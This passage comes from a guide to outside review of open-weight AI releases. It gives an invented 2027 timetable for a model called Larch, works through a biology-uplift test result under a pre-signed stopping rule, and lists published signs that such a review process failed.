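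- degrees of danger, because it sorts every model into safe or dangerous;
- new ways of improving the model that people discover after its release;
- the value of waiting, since an owner that postpones can still publish later, while one that publishes can't change its mind.

### A timetable for Larch

The dates below are for an invented release in 2027. The owner set them by working backwards from the board meeting on 27 April and gave the most time to the biology test.

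| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The owner signs the stopping rule and gives copies to the researchers and to the person who settles disputes. |
| 18 January | Reviewers receive the evaluation results, data documentation and descriptions of safeguards. |
| 25 January–19 February | The university group runs its hiring study through the research API. |
| 29 January | Reviewers name any serious danger that the owner hasn't tested for. |
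| 1 February–12 March | The biology evaluator fine-tunes the version without refusals on the owner's servers. |
| 15–26 February | The auditor searches the training data for test questions on the owner's machines and, if necessary, reads the relevant code. |
| 19 March | All researchers deliver their findings and numbered recommendations. |
| 16 April | The owner finishes its repairs and answers every recommendation in writing. |
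| 23 April | The researchers report whether the repairs worked. |
| 27 April | The board applies the stopping rule and decides. |
| 4 May | The owner and the researchers publish their reports and replies. |
| 11 May | Earliest date for the open-weight release. |

The biology evaluator gets 30 working days instead of the minimum 20. The owner has four weeks to respond to recommendations. If an important one takes longer, the owner postpones the release. The week between publication and release gives other experts a chance to spot a mistake while the owner can still stop the release.

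Larch's release would depart from this schedule. Its best fine-tuned version scored 63% on the biology questions and the biologists averaged 55%, so under the rule the owner signed in January, the weights stay private on 11 May. The board can still use its April meeting to decide what to do next. It might keep the API open, since the owner can repair the filters and watch for misuse there, and set 27 July as the date for a new decision.

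By then the owner could retrain the best open-weight models in the same way to see whether they also beat the biologists, though a similar score would only show that Larch adds little to an existing danger. The owner could also test whether novices do better at harmless laboratory tasks with Larch's help, which the written questions don't measure. Before either study begins, the owner should write down which results would permit release.

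### Signs that the process has failed

An outsider can often spot a failed process from the published documents, even without seeing the confidential evidence.

**The findings came after the decision.** Readers can check for this by comparing when the researchers delivered their findings with when the owner decided on or announced the release. The publication date is less useful because researchers may publish after they deliver their findings. METR, for example, published its account of gpt-oss in October but advised OpenAI before the release. If an owner promises to release the weights on 11 May while the biology test is still running, the evaluator's work probably can't affect the decision.

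**Nobody can say what would have stopped the release.** The owner should be able to say which result would have changed the decision and when it wrote that down. "We looked at all the evidence" isn't a stopping rule, because it fits any result. If the owner has a good reason to keep secret the limit that would stop a release, an outside reviewer can still confirm that the limit was set before the test and that the model stayed below it.

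**The owner leaves recommendations unanswered.** An owner can reject recommendations, since reviewers can be wrong or disagree with each other, but it should say which ones it rejected and why. Totals such as "we adopted most of the recommendations" can mislead, because an owner can adopt ten easy wording changes and ignore the one recommendation that would have delayed the launch. It helps to check first what happened to the urgent recommendations, and whether the reviewers agree that the owner carried them out.
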